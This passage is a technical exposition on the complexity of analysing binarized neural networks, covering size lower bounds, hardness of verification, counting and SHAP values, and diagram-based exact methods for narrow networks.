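| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table comes from a smaller one by a general rule. If a table A works, so does the table with the rows [A, A, I] and [A, −A, 0], where I is the identity matrix. To see why, we split the differences into three groups, u, v and t, and suppose that all sums are 0. The lower rows give Au = Av, and the upper rows then give 2Au + t = 0. Every entry of t is therefore even, and since each entry can only be −1, 0 or 1, t is 0. Then Au = Av = 0, and because A works, u and v are 0 too.

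Starting from the single entry 1, the rule produces tables with 1, 2, 4 and 8 rows for 1, 3, 8 and 20 bits. Together these four tables cover 32 bits with 15 sums. Each sum needs two neurons, one for "at least 0" and one for "at most 0", so 30 first-layer neurons and one output neuron can test whether two 32-bit strings are equal. Kilic and colleagues also proved, for designs of this type only, that m bits need at least m/(½ log2(m) + 1) sums, which for m = 32 means at least 10 sums and 20 neurons. For large m, their construction uses about four times as many neurons as the partial-sum bound of m/log2(m + 1), so that bound has the right order of growth. Their explicit tables contain zeros, but they cite an older theorem by Beck that tables of similar size exist with only −1 and 1.

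The partial-sum argument concerns exact computation. A network that always answers "different" is wrong on only one in 2^32 pairs of 32-bit strings, so a narrow network can make no errors on a test set and still not compute equality. The same partial sums can also serve as the nodes of a decision diagram.

The bound on the first layer does not hold if skip connections run from the input to later layers. Later neurons can read x directly, so two strings with the same first-layer sums may still produce different outputs. A weaker form of the argument still holds if w is the number of neurons, in any layer, that read the input.

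Another limit for equality depends on how many neurons are on at once. Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, define the energy e of a network as the largest number of neurons that output 1 on the same input. Their theorem implies that a network for the equality of m-bit strings satisfies

m ≤ e · d · (log2 s + log2 c + log2 m),

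where s is the number of neurons, c is the largest weight and d is the number of layers including the output. Consider a network with 1,000 neurons in three layers, all with weights −1 or +1, that compares strings of 1,000 bits. By this bound, some input must turn on at least 17 neurons at once. Adding neurons barely relaxes the limit, since their number enters only through its logarithm, while adding layers relaxes it in proportion.

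### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are 1. A BNN can compute it with n neurons in one hidden layer. Neuron k has only positive weights and threshold k, so it is on when at least k input bits are 1. If c bits are 1, neurons 1 to c are on and the rest are off. The output neuron uses the literals h1, ¬h2, h3, ¬h4 and so on, where hk is the output of neuron k. The number of true literals is n/2 rounded down if c is even, and one more if c is odd, so the output neuron computes parity if its threshold is the larger of these two numbers.

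For the input 10110, c = 3 and the hidden layer outputs 11100. Three literals are true (h1, h3 and ¬h4), which is exactly the threshold for n = 5, so the output is 1.

Finding the minimum number of first-layer neurons needed to compute parity is a geometry problem. The 2^n inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins two corners that differ in one bit. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so at least one first-layer neuron must change its output along every edge. Otherwise the later layers would receive the same bits for both inputs and produce the same answer. Each neuron's threshold defines a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the cube, and the neuron's output changes along exactly the edges that this surface cuts. Together, the first layer's hyperplanes must therefore cut all n · 2^(n−1) edges. Yehuda and Yehudayoff (2021) point out in *Slicing the hypercube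 is not easy* that this holds at any network depth.

Several arrangements of n hyperplanes cut every edge of the n-dimensional cube. The parity network above uses parallel hyperplanes, while Computational Complexity's *Slicing the Hypercube* (2021) gives the simplest alternative, one hyperplane per bit, which copies the input. Fewer than n can also suffice if the weights are unrestricted. Paterson needed about 5n/6, and *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (2026) reduced this to about 4n/5, using 8 hyperplanes that cut all 5,120 edges of the ten-dimensional cube.

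A simple lower bound comes from counting edges. According to Klein (2022), in *Slicing all Edges of an n-cube Requires n^{2/3} Hyperplanes*, one hyperplane cuts at most ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) edges, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n bits. That is a share of roughly √(2/(πn)) of all edges, so the first layer needs at least about √(πn/2) neurons, or 13 for n = 100. Improving on the square root took decades:

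| Lower bound for arbitrary weights, up to constants | Source |
|---|---|
| n^0.5 | O'Neil |
| n^0.51 | Yehuda and Yehudayoff |
| n^(2/3), divided by a power of log n | Klein |
| n^(13/19), divided by a power of log n | Sauermann and Xu |

The last entry comes from *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025). It matters only for theory, because its constant is so small that the formula gives less than one neuron even for n = 10^20. Mathematicians conjecture that the true number grows in proportion to n.

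The conjecture has been proved for BNNs. Sauermann and Xu (2025), in *Nondegenerate hyperplane covers of the hypercube*, recall an older result that at least n/2 neurons are necessary if every weight is −1 or +1, so the minimum for a strict BNN is between n/2 and n. They prove a lower bound of n/(4C) for whole-number weights from −C to C, which gives n/4 for weights of −1, 0 and 1.

The proof for C = 1 starts from the fact that flipping one input bit can change a counting neuron's output only if exactly R or R − 1 of its literals are true. Each condition defines a hyperplane through corners of the cube. For every corner and every bit, one of these hyperplanes must contain the corner and involve the bit. Sauermann and Xu showed that any family with this property has at least n/2 members. The w neurons provide 2w hyperplanes, so w is at least n/4.

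The proof of the claim about families starts with the corner that lies on the fewest hyperplanes and relabels the bits so that this corner is all zeros. It then picks at least half of the bits so that any nonzero pattern on them misses at least one hyperplane through zero. No corner lies on fewer hyperplanes than zero does, so each such pattern must lie on a hyperplane that avoids zero. The hyperplanes that avoid zero therefore cover all the nonzero patterns on the chosen bits. By a theorem of Alon and Füredi, this requires at least as many hyperplanes as there are chosen bits.

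This argument also fails with skip connections, as parity shows. Let c again be the number of ones among 15 bits, and suppose each neuron receives the input and the outputs h1, h2, h3 of any earlier neurons. The first neuron tests whether c ≥ 8, the second whether c − 8h1 ≥ 4, the third whether c − 8h1 − 4h2 ≥ 2, and the last whether c − 8h1 − 4h2 − 2h3 ≥ 1, which is true exactly when c is odd. The first layer has one neuron, although without skip connections the edge count would require at least five.

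### What a second hidden layer adds

Circuit theorists studied networks of this kind long before BNNs. A threshold circuit is made of gates that each compare a weighted sum of bits with a threshold, and a BNN is a threshold circuit whose weights are all −1 or +1. The best-known example of a function that needs far fewer gates with another layer is the inner product modulo 2. It takes two m-bit strings x and y and outputs 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd.

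If weights of 0 are available, two hidden layers with m neurons each are enough to compute the parity of the terms "x_i and y_i" over all positions i. The first layer computes the terms, and the second layer and the output neuron compute their parity. With a single hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially, and the proof again uses partial sums.

We can write the function as a table with a row for each x and a column for each y, where the entry is −1 if the output is 1 and +1 otherwise. Lindsey's lemma limits how unbalanced any part of this table can be. If we pick any r rows and c columns, the entries where they meet add up to at most √(r · c · 2^m) in absolute value.

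For any one hidden neuron, rows with the same partial sum give the neuron the same output in every column, so the entries where it is on form at most m + 1 such blocks. Adding the limits for these blocks shows that the neuron's average agreement with the function, measured as the mean of its output bit times the table entry, is at most √(m + 1)/2^(m/2), so each neuron by itself contains almost no information about the answer.

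The output neuron adds up w of these bits, after we absorb any negations into the hidden neurons. To be right on every input, its count has to be at least 1/2 above or below a threshold placed midway between two whole numbers. Averaged over all inputs, the w small agreements must then add up to at least 1/2, apart from a negligible term. This gives

w ≥ about 2^(m/2)/(2√(m + 1)).

For m = 64, a single hidden layer needs about 266 million neurons, while two hidden layers need 64 each.

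Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, used the classical lower bound for this function to prove a similar result for real-valued networks. They constructed a slowly varying function on the unit ball that networks with two hidden layers can approximate to any accuracy at moderate size. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights to bring the error below 0.05. Circuit bounds do not transfer automatically, because a real-valued network only has to be approximately right on most inputs. They therefore showed how to turn a network that is right on average into one that is right on every Boolean input.

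A second hidden layer can provably save exponentially many neurons, but no one has proved the same for a tenth. Comparable results for deeper networks would be much harder to prove. Safran and colleagues cite work by Vardi and Shamir showing that separations starting at three hidden layers would settle long-standing open problems about threshold circuits.

Depth can also compensate for small weights. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved that circuits with weights of moderate size can simulate any threshold circuit with at most twice as many layers and only polynomially more gates. De Colnet and Marquis, in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, extended this to BNNs and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the translation. However, the algorithm may add many more layers, and they warn that it may be impractical.

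Two steps of their translation also explain how a strict BNN can do without large weights and zeros:

- To imitate a weight of 5, the network uses five copies of the sending neuron.
- To imitate a weight of 0, it gives the sending neuron a twin and connects the two with weights +1 and −1, which cancel. Real connections then count twice, so the receiving neuron's threshold doubles.

Input bits cannot have twins, so removing zero weights from the first layer requires an extra layer. The inner-product network above therefore has a strict BNN equivalent with three hidden layers and polynomially many neurons.

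### Which classifiers translate into which

The translations by de Colnet and Marquis also cover other common classifiers. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches an answer. A random forest gives many trees equal votes, and boosted trees weight each vote. For each pair of these models, de Colnet and Marquis determined whether every classifier of one type has an equivalent of the other type that is at most polynomially larger.

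| From | To | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Random forest | Polynomial |
| Random forest | Boosted trees | Polynomial |
| Boosted trees | BNN | Polynomial |
| Threshold network with any weights | BNN | Polynomial, possibly with many more layers |
| BNN | Boosted trees | Exponential, for example for parity |
| Boosted trees | Random forest | Exponential |
| Random forest | Decision tree | Exponential, for example for majority |

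Converting boosted trees to a BNN is straightforward. Each path through a tree is a conjunction of literals, which one counting neuron can test, and the final weighted vote is another threshold. The reverse conversion can require exponentially many paths. A BNN computes the parity of n inputs with n hidden neurons, but boosted trees need at least about (4/3)^(n/2)/4 paths once n is large enough. For n = 200, that formula gives nearly 800 billion.

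The gap between boosted trees and random forests comes only from the size of the weights. de Colnet and Marquis show this with a function from the same work by Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov. About n² small boosted trees can compute it, but any random forest that does so has size at least on the order of 2^(n/2)/n^(5/2). Like a random forest, a BNN has no weighted votes, but its additional layers let it simulate them with a polynomial increase in size.

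The comparison also includes conjunctive normal form (CNF), the usual input format of SAT solvers. A CNF formula is a list of conditions that each require at least one of several literals to be true. A single BNN neuron can compute the majority function, but a CNF formula for it that uses only the original inputs as variables is exponentially long in the number of inputs. Encodings for solvers avoid this growth by adding a variable for each intermediate result.

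Decomposable negation normal form (DNNF) is a more compact format than decision diagrams, which it includes as a special case. de Colnet and Marquis show that some random forests have no DNNF of polynomial size. Since every random forest can be represented by a BNN of polynomial size, some BNNs also have no small DNNF, so no method can build a small decision diagram for them.

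## Judging how hard a question is before trying to answer it

Some BNNs have no small decision diagram, but another method might still answer questions about them quickly. To show that no method is fast on all networks, complexity theorists use a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network. For BNNs, the translation needs only one hidden layer, as long as that layer can be wide.

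### One neuron per clause

In a 3-CNF formula, each condition, called a clause, requires at least one of three literals to be true. The problem 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes such a formula true. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. Take this formula with three clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4)

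The network has one hidden neuron per clause, which reads the clause's three literals and has cardinality threshold 1. The output neuron reads the three hidden neurons and has threshold 3. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write the same rules with −1 and +1. Their clause neuron adds the constant 2 to the sum of its literals and takes the sign:

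| True literals | Sum | Sum + 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | off |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | on |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | on |

For m clauses, the output neuron subtracts m − 1 from the sum of the clause neurons. If all of them are on, the result is m − (m − 1) = 1. If one is off, the sum falls by 2 and the result is −1. Four inputs show the whole network at work:

| Input x1x2x3x4 | True literals in each clause | Hidden bits | Output |
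|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1, 1, 2 | 111 | 1 |
| 0010 | 0, 2, 2 | 011 | 0 |
| 1000 | 2, 0, 3 | 101 | 0 |
| 0111 | 1, 3, 0 | 110 | 0 |

Each clause is false on two of the 16 inputs, and no input makes two clauses false. The formula is therefore true on ten inputs, and the network outputs 1 on exactly those ten.

The same construction works for any 3-CNF formula, and writing down the network takes little longer than writing down the formula. A fast method for finding an input that produces a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. One forward pass can check a proposed input, so the problem is also in NP and is therefore NP-complete, even with one hidden layer.

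Cheng and colleagues had already proved NP-completeness in 2017 with a slightly different network. Its neurons have no adjustable threshold, so the proof gets the constant −2 from a bias of −1 and an extra input that the question fixes at +1. For the clause x3 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ x6, the sum is −x3 + x5 − x6 − x7 − 1, where x7 is the extra input. The sum is +1 if the clause is false and at most −1 otherwise. The network has no output neuron, and the question is whether some input turns every neuron off.

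### Counting, robustness and SHAP values

Every assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one input of the network, so a method that counts the inputs with output 1 also counts the formula's solutions. Counting those solutions is #P-complete, so counting the inputs with output 1 is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

Robustness, by contrast, is a claim about all allowed inputs. A single failing input proves that the answer is "no", but a "yes" has no obvious short proof. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class co-NP. Suppose we start from an input that makes one clause false and allow every bit to flip. The network is robust at this input exactly when the formula has no solution, so checking robustness is as hard as any problem in co-NP. If the auditor allows only a fixed number ε of flips, there are roughly n^ε cases to check, which is polynomial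 in n. Whether a set of features is a sufficient reason also depends on all inputs that share those feature values.

Networks that are not binarized can also be this hard to check. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that, for ReLU networks, deciding robustness and deciding whether two networks compute the same function are both co-NP-complete. Giving a short proof of a "no" answer takes more work for these networks, because a failing input is a list of real numbers that may have no short description. Wurm's proof instead records whether each neuron's sum is positive. That turns the network into a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. If every neuron simply passes on its sum, the robustness questions are in P. The difficulty comes from having to decide, for many neurons at once, which side of a threshold each is on.

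SHAP values are hard to compute because they can be used to count the inputs on which a network outputs 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the SHAP values of all the features add up to the output on the given input minus the average output. On 1010 the example network outputs 1 and its average is 10/16, so the four values add up to 0.375. Reversing the calculation gives 16 · (1 − 0.375) = 10 inputs with output 1. A fast method for computing SHAP values would therefore also be a fast way to count these inputs. Marzouk and colleagues use this link in their proof that a fixed depth does not help.

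### The same proof with every connection present

Cheng and colleagues, and Goyal and Dutta, connect each clause neuron only to its own three variables. A neuron in a strict BNN is connected to every input, with weight −1 or +1, so these earlier proofs leave open whether strict networks are easier to check. Strict networks are no easier, even with one hidden layer.

The translation by de Colnet and Marquis cancels unwanted connections by giving each sending neuron a twin, which is impossible for input bits. But we do not need a network that computes the same function on the same inputs. We can give each variable x_i a partner input x_i′ and let the network reject every input on which the two agree. With n variables there are 2n inputs, each −1 or +1. Let S be the sum of all inputs, and let S_j be the same sum with the signs of x_j and x_j′ flipped, so that

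S_j = S − 2(x_j + x_j′).

The hidden layer contains n + 2 neurons that check the partners. One tests S ≥ 0, one tests S ≤ 0, and the other n test S_j ≥ 0, one for each j. All their weights are −1 or +1, and each neuron fires when at least n of its 2n literals are true.

Suppose all n + 2 neurons are on. Then S = 0, so S_j ≥ 0 gives x_j + x_j′ ≤ 0 for every j. These n pair sums add up to S = 0, so none of them can be negative, and x_j + x_j′ = 0 for every j. Conversely, if all partners are opposite, S and every S_j are 0, so all n + 2 neurons are on.

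The clause neurons can now ignore variables they do not need:

- A pair that does not occur in the clause gets weights +1 and +1, which contribute x_i + x_i′ = 0.
- For the literal x_i, the pair gets weights +1 and −1 and contributes 2x_i.
- For the literal ¬x_i, the pair gets weights −1 and +1 and contributes −2x_i.

A true literal adds 2 and a false one subtracts 2, so the sum is −6 if the clause is false and at least −2 otherwise. The corresponding counts are n − 3 and at least n − 1, so the threshold is n − 1. The output neuron is on only if all m + n + 2 hidden neurons are on.

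This gives eight inputs and nine hidden neurons for the three-clause formula. The neuron for x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3 has threshold 3 and weights +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, in the order x1, x1′, x2, x2′ and so on. The tests with one pair flipped are necessary. If x1 and x1′ are both +1, x2 and x2′ are both −1, and the two inputs in every other pair are opposite, then S is 0 and the two plain tests accept the input. But S_1 is −4, so the test for the first pair rejects it.

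The strict network outputs 1 on ten of its 256 inputs, one for each solution of the formula. Because the construction preserves the number of solutions, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, deciding whether any input gives 1 is NP-complete, and counting such inputs and computing SHAP values are both #P-hard.

### Covering part of an image

The difficulty also depends on how freely the question lets the input vary. Goyal and Dutta studied occlusion, in which a rectangular window covers part of an image. If every pixel in the window may take its own grey level, deciding whether some occlusion changes the class is NP-complete. Their proof lets the window cover the whole image and adds a layer that compares each pixel with 127.5, so that the pixels serve as the variables of a formula.

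If the whole window has one colour c, the problem is in P for any width and depth. For a fixed window position, the sum of first-layer neuron k is

s_k = m_k · c + q_k,

where m_k adds up the neuron's weights inside the window and q_k collects everything else. This is a straight line in c, so the neuron's output changes at most once, at c = −q_k/m_k. With w first-layer neurons there are at most w such breakpoints. Between two neighbouring breakpoints the first layer's output is constant, and so is everything computed from it. Later layers cannot add breakpoints.

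The example by Goyal and Dutta has a six-pixel image, a window over four of the pixels and two first-layer neurons with sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. The printed table of activations contains errors, but computing every layer from the stated weights gives class 3 for the original image, for every colour below −1.5 and for every colour from −1 upward. Only colours from −1.5 up to, but not including, −1 give class 1. The exact method is certain to find this interval, which a few randomly chosen colours could easily miss.

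The printed algorithm needs two corrections. It tests every breakpoint and one colour below the smallest, which is enough only if all slopes m_k are positive. A neuron with the sum 5 − c is on at c = 5 and c = 4.9, the two colours tested, so the algorithm misses that it turns off above 5. Also testing one colour between each pair of neighbouring breakpoints and one above the largest fixes this and requires at most 2w + 1 colours per position. The stated running time also multiplies the sizes of all layers together, which would make it grow exponentially with depth. A forward pass takes time proportional only to the sum of the products of neighbouring layer sizes, so the problem is still in P.

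A 5 × 5 window has 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image. With 100 first-layer neurons, the check takes at most 576 · 201 = 115,776 forward passes. If colours are ordinary grey levels, one can also try all 256 at each position, which takes 147,456 passes.

The argument extends to a few independent colours. With two colours, each neuron's threshold is a line in the plane, and 100 lines divide it into at most 5,051 regions. With k colours, the number of regions grows roughly like w^k, which is polynomial in w for each fixed k. If every pixel has its own colour, k is the number of pixels and the bound is too large to be useful.

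### Large weights make two neurons enough

The reductions so far need a wide layer. Without binary weights, two first-layer neurons are enough. The subset-sum problem asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target T, and it is NP-complete. For the numbers 13, 22, 37 and 41 and the target 76, let each input bit say whether to include the corresponding number. One neuron tests

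13x1 + 22x2 + 37x3 + 41x4 ≥ 76,

and the other tests whether the same sum is at most 76. Both are on only for the input 1101, because 13 + 22 + 41 = 76 and no other selection works. An output neuron that demands both completes the network.

For networks with arbitrary whole-number weights, existence is therefore NP-complete even at width 2 and depth 1, so limiting the width does not help. Counting is hard even for a single neuron. If some input turns a neuron with large weights on or off, we can find one by inspection, but counting the inputs that turn it on is #P-hard. For a BNN neuron with n literals, the count is C(n, R) + C(n, R + 1) + … + C(n, n). Marzouk and colleagues report the same contrast for SHAP values, which are already intractable for one sigmoid neuron with unrestricted weights.

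The hard cases require weights with many digits. If no weight exceeds C in absolute value, each first-layer sum has at most 2nC + 1 possible values, and a method can track them all. A BNN imitates larger weights by copying neurons, but this does not carry the hardness over to BNNs, because a weight near 2^31 would take about two billion copies.

### Binary weights make inputs interchangeable

In a BNN with w first-layer neurons, each input bit has a column of w weights, one for each neuron. There are only 2^w possible columns, or 3^w if connections may be missing. Two inputs with the same column are interchangeable, since swapping their values doesn't change any first-layer sum. The first layer's output therefore depends only on how many inputs with each column are 1.

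Suppose two neurons read 100 inputs, 25 of each of the four kinds (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). Let k1 to k4 be the number of ones in each kind. Out of more than 10^30 inputs, only 26^4 = 456,976 combinations remain to consider. The numbers of true literals are

neuron 1: k1 + k2 + (25 − k3) + (25 − k4)

neuron 2: k1 + (25 − k2) + k3 + (25 − k4)

If the thresholds are 80 and 70, both neurons can be on, for example with k1 = 25, k2 = 5 and k3 = k4 = 0. If the thresholds are 80 and 71, both can't be on, because the two counts add up to 50 + 2k1 + 2(25 − k4), which is at most 150, and the thresholds add up to 151.

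The same idea gives a general method for deciding whether some input produces a given output. Let n_t be the number of inputs of kind t, k_t the number of those that are 1, and c_it the weight that neuron i gives each input of kind t.

1. List all 2^w patterns of first-layer outputs. Run the later layers once on each pattern and keep those that lead to the desired output.
2. For each pattern kept, write one inequality per neuron. The sum Σ c_it · (2k_t − n_t), taken over all kinds t, must reach the neuron's threshold if its bit is 1 and stay below it if its bit is 0.
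3. Ask whether whole numbers k_t between 0 and n_t satisfy all w inequalities.

Step 3 is an integer program, a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. It has at most 2^w variables, however many inputs the network has. Lenstra proved in 1983 that an integer program with p variables can be solved in time g(p) times a fixed power of the program's length, for some function g. With p = 2^w, existence is therefore FPT in first-layer width. The later layers only have to be evaluated, so they can have any depth, any width and even any weights.

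Robustness fits the same scheme. Each kind of input splits in two according to the bit's current value, and one more inequality limits the total number of flips to ε. Some side conditions do not fit, such as an arbitrary formula that the auditor uses to restrict the inputs. Two inputs with the same column may play different roles in the formula, so the question can be as hard as 3-SAT again.

The result describes how the exponent behaves but gives little information about actual running times. For w = 10, the program has up to 1,024 variables, and the general running-time bounds for that many variables are astronomical. A newer theorem by Eisenbrand and Weismantel uses the small size of all the coefficients to reduce the factor to roughly w^(w²), up to constants in the exponent. For w = 10, that is still about 10^100. The algorithm for narrow networks, an XP method, keeps w running counts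 while reading the input. It needs at most (n + 1)^w combinations of counts, or about 10^30 for w = 10 and n = 1,000. At that size it has a better guarantee than the FPT method, although the FPT method's guarantee is better for large enough n.

### What bounding depth, width and threshold achieves

Marzouk and colleagues convert a BNN into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays whose product gives the network's output on every input. If W is the width, D the depth and R the largest cardinality threshold, the conversion takes time R^W times a polynomial in D and the number of inputs. A threshold never needs to be much larger than the number of values a neuron receives, so the time is polynomial for each fixed W. For a network with 784 inputs and width 5, R^W is about 3 × 10^14 if thresholds go up to 784, and 100,000 if they go up to 10.

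One can compute SHAP values from the tensor train in polynomial time, and counting is even easier. Each bound in the table applies with all other quantities unrestricted.

| Question | Depth bounded | Width bounded | Width and threshold bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an input with a given output exist? | Proved: NP-complete with one hidden layer | Derived above: FPT, and only the first layer has to be narrow | FPT, follows from width alone |
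| How many such inputs are there? | Proved: #P-hard with one hidden layer | Proved: XP. Unsettled: FPT | Proved: FPT |
| What are the SHAP values? | Proved: #P-hard with one hidden layer | Proved: XP. Unsettled: FPT | Proved: FPT |

The integer program does not settle the two open entries, because it finds only one suitable combination of the numbers k_t, while a count has to add up all suitable combinations, each weighted by the number of inputs it represents. There can be about n^w or more of these combinations, but nothing above rules out a faster way to compute the sum.

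Small thresholds without small width do not make a network easier to check if connections may be missing. In the clause network, every hidden neuron has threshold 1. If the output neuron also has threshold 1 and takes the negated clause bits as input, it outputs 1 when at least one clause is false. Deciding whether the network can output 0 is therefore still 3-SAT.

In a strict network, by contrast, a neuron that reads all n inputs and has a small threshold R is off only when fewer than R of its literals are true, which happens on at most about n^(R−1) inputs. If all first-layer neurons are like this, an auditor can list every input that turns any of them off. Every other input turns them all on and so produces the same first-layer output. But because such neurons are on for almost every input, they distinguish very little.

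### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hardness results for existence and robustness assume only that P and NP differ. Those for counting and SHAP values need only the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves #P-hard problems. Whether P equals NP was still open in November 2026, as Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

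Many finer results in complexity theory assumed more. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

times a polynomial, and it also counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) likewise decides and counts, and comes with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. By late November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

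These running times still exceed every polynomial, so all the hardness entries in the table stand. But a common way to show that an XP algorithm is the best possible has lost its support. Under ETH, for example, no algorithm could find k mutually connected points in a network of n points in time f(k) · n^o(k), which made the obvious n^O(k) search essentially optimal. A similar argument that counting for narrow BNNs needs an exponent proportional to w would now need a different assumption. As Computational Complexity points out, the bounds derived from ETH may still be true.

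Cheng and colleagues save work in BNNs by letting neurons in a layer share the count over inputs to which they give the same weights. They proved that finding the best way to share is NP-hard, and that approximating it arbitrarily well would yield a randomized algorithm that solves SAT in time 2^(n^ε) for any chosen ε > 0. Their proof mentions ETH, but the new algorithms don't undermine the theorem because they are far slower than 2^(n^ε) for small ε. The theorem therefore still gives a reason to expect no such approximation.

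The new algorithms also don't speed up questions about wide BNNs, even in theory. They are fast relative to the number of variables in the formula, and translating counting neurons into clauses adds variables. With standard encodings, 100 neurons that read 784 inputs need at least tens of thousands of extra variables, while trying every input takes 2^784 steps. The extra variables add more to the running time than the slightly smaller exponent removes. Computational Complexity gives the same explanation for why subset sum does not benefit.

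The refutation has no practical effect on solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula larger than that. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the search method inside modern SAT solvers.

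### Trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode formulas, and networks are not trained to do that. A particular trained network may be easy to analyse, although no theorem guarantees it.

Difficulty can vary between questions about the same network. Cheng and colleagues examined a traffic-sign network with 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 500 neurons. They asked whether any input could raise the scores of two classes to a given level at once. At level 200, their solver found such an input in about four minutes. At level 475, it took 31 minutes without shared counts, and 41 with them, to prove that none exists. At level 300, it gave no answer within 90 minutes. They suspect this level is close to where the answer changes from yes to no. The width was the same each time, so an auditor cannot predict a solver's running time from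 width alone.

The hardness also concerns exact answers, not estimates. Whatever the network's width, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of failing inputs to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But sampling misses very rare failures, as it does when used to check the translation.

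## Turning a narrow network into a diagram that answers exactly

If a network has only a few neurons in its first hidden layer, an auditor can answer many questions about it exactly without a solver. The method reads the input bits one at a time and keeps a running count for each first-layer neuron. It treats partial inputs that lead to the same counts as one, so the work depends on the number of possible combinations of counts instead of the 2^n possible inputs. Marzouk and colleagues build their tensor train this way.

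### One counter per neuron

Take a network with n binary inputs, w neurons in the first hidden layer and one output bit.

1. List all 2^w patterns of first-layer outputs, run the later layers on each pattern and store the results in a table.
2. Put the inputs in any order and set one counter per first-layer neuron to 0.
3. Read the next bit. Add 1 to the counter of every neuron whose literal for this bit is true, unless the counter has already reached that neuron's cardinality threshold R.
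4. After the last bit, a neuron is on exactly if its counter stands at R. Look up the resulting pattern in the table.

Stopping a counter at R loses nothing, because a neuron with R true literals stays on whatever the remaining bits are.

Suppose there are four inputs and two first-layer neurons. Neuron 1 has the literals x1, x2, ¬x3 and x4 and threshold 3. Neuron 2 has the literals x1, ¬x2, x3 and ¬x4 and threshold 2. A second hidden layer tests "at least one of h1 and h2" and "at least one of ¬h1 and ¬h2", and the output neuron requires both. The table from step 1 is therefore 00 → 0, 01 → 1, 10 → 1 and 11 → 0. For the input 1011, the counters develop as follows:

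| Bit read | Neurons whose literal is true | Counters |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0, 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 1 |
| x2 = 0 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| x3 = 1 | 2 (already at its threshold) | 1, 2 |
| x4 = 1 | 1 | 2, 2 |

Neuron 1 is off and neuron 2 is on, so the output is 1.

For a single input, this is just a slow forward pass. But the same steps can follow all inputs at once if we store, for every combination of counter values, how many partial inputs lead to it. In the example there are 2 combinations after the first bit, then 4, 6 and finally 7:

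| Final counters | Number of inputs | First-layer pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 01 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 01 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 00 | 0 |
| 3, 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3, 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3, 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 on 10 of the 16 inputs. If a network has several classes instead of one output bit, the table stores the class.

### From counters to a diagram

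We can draw each combination of counter values as a node with two arrows, one for each value of the next bit. The result is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph in which we check the bits in a fixed order and follow the arrows to the function's value.

Merging nodes that give the same output for every continuation often makes the diagram smaller. Just before x4, the example has six combinations but only three kinds of behaviour: output x4, output ¬x4, or output 1 whatever x4 is. Working backward, the four combinations before x3 merge into two, and the two before x2 merge into one. So x1 never affects the output, even though both first-layer neurons take it as input. This is hard to see from the weights. The final diagram has five decision nodes.

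For a given order of the inputs, each function has only one fully merged diagram, so two networks compute the same function exactly when their merged diagrams are identical.

The tensor train expresses the same steps with matrices. For each input j there are two matrices, A_j(0) and A_j(1), with one row and one column per combination of counter values. An entry is 1 if reading that bit value leads from the row's combination to the column's, and 0 otherwise. If the row vector s marks the starting combination and the column vector v lists the final outputs, the network computes

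f(x) = s · A_1(x_1) · A_2(x_2) · … · A_n(x_n) · v.

A single neuron needs matrices with R + 1 rows. For several neurons, we use the Kronecker product of their matrices, which contains every product of one entry from each matrix.

Replacing each A_j(x_j) with the sum A_j(0) + A_j(1) adds up the outputs for all inputs, which gives 10 in the example. If bit j is 1 with probability p_j, independently of the others, replacing each A_j(x_j) with (1 − p_j) · A_j(0) + p_j · A_j(1) gives the probability that the network outputs 1. SHAP values can also be computed from a product of this kind.

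### How large the diagram can become

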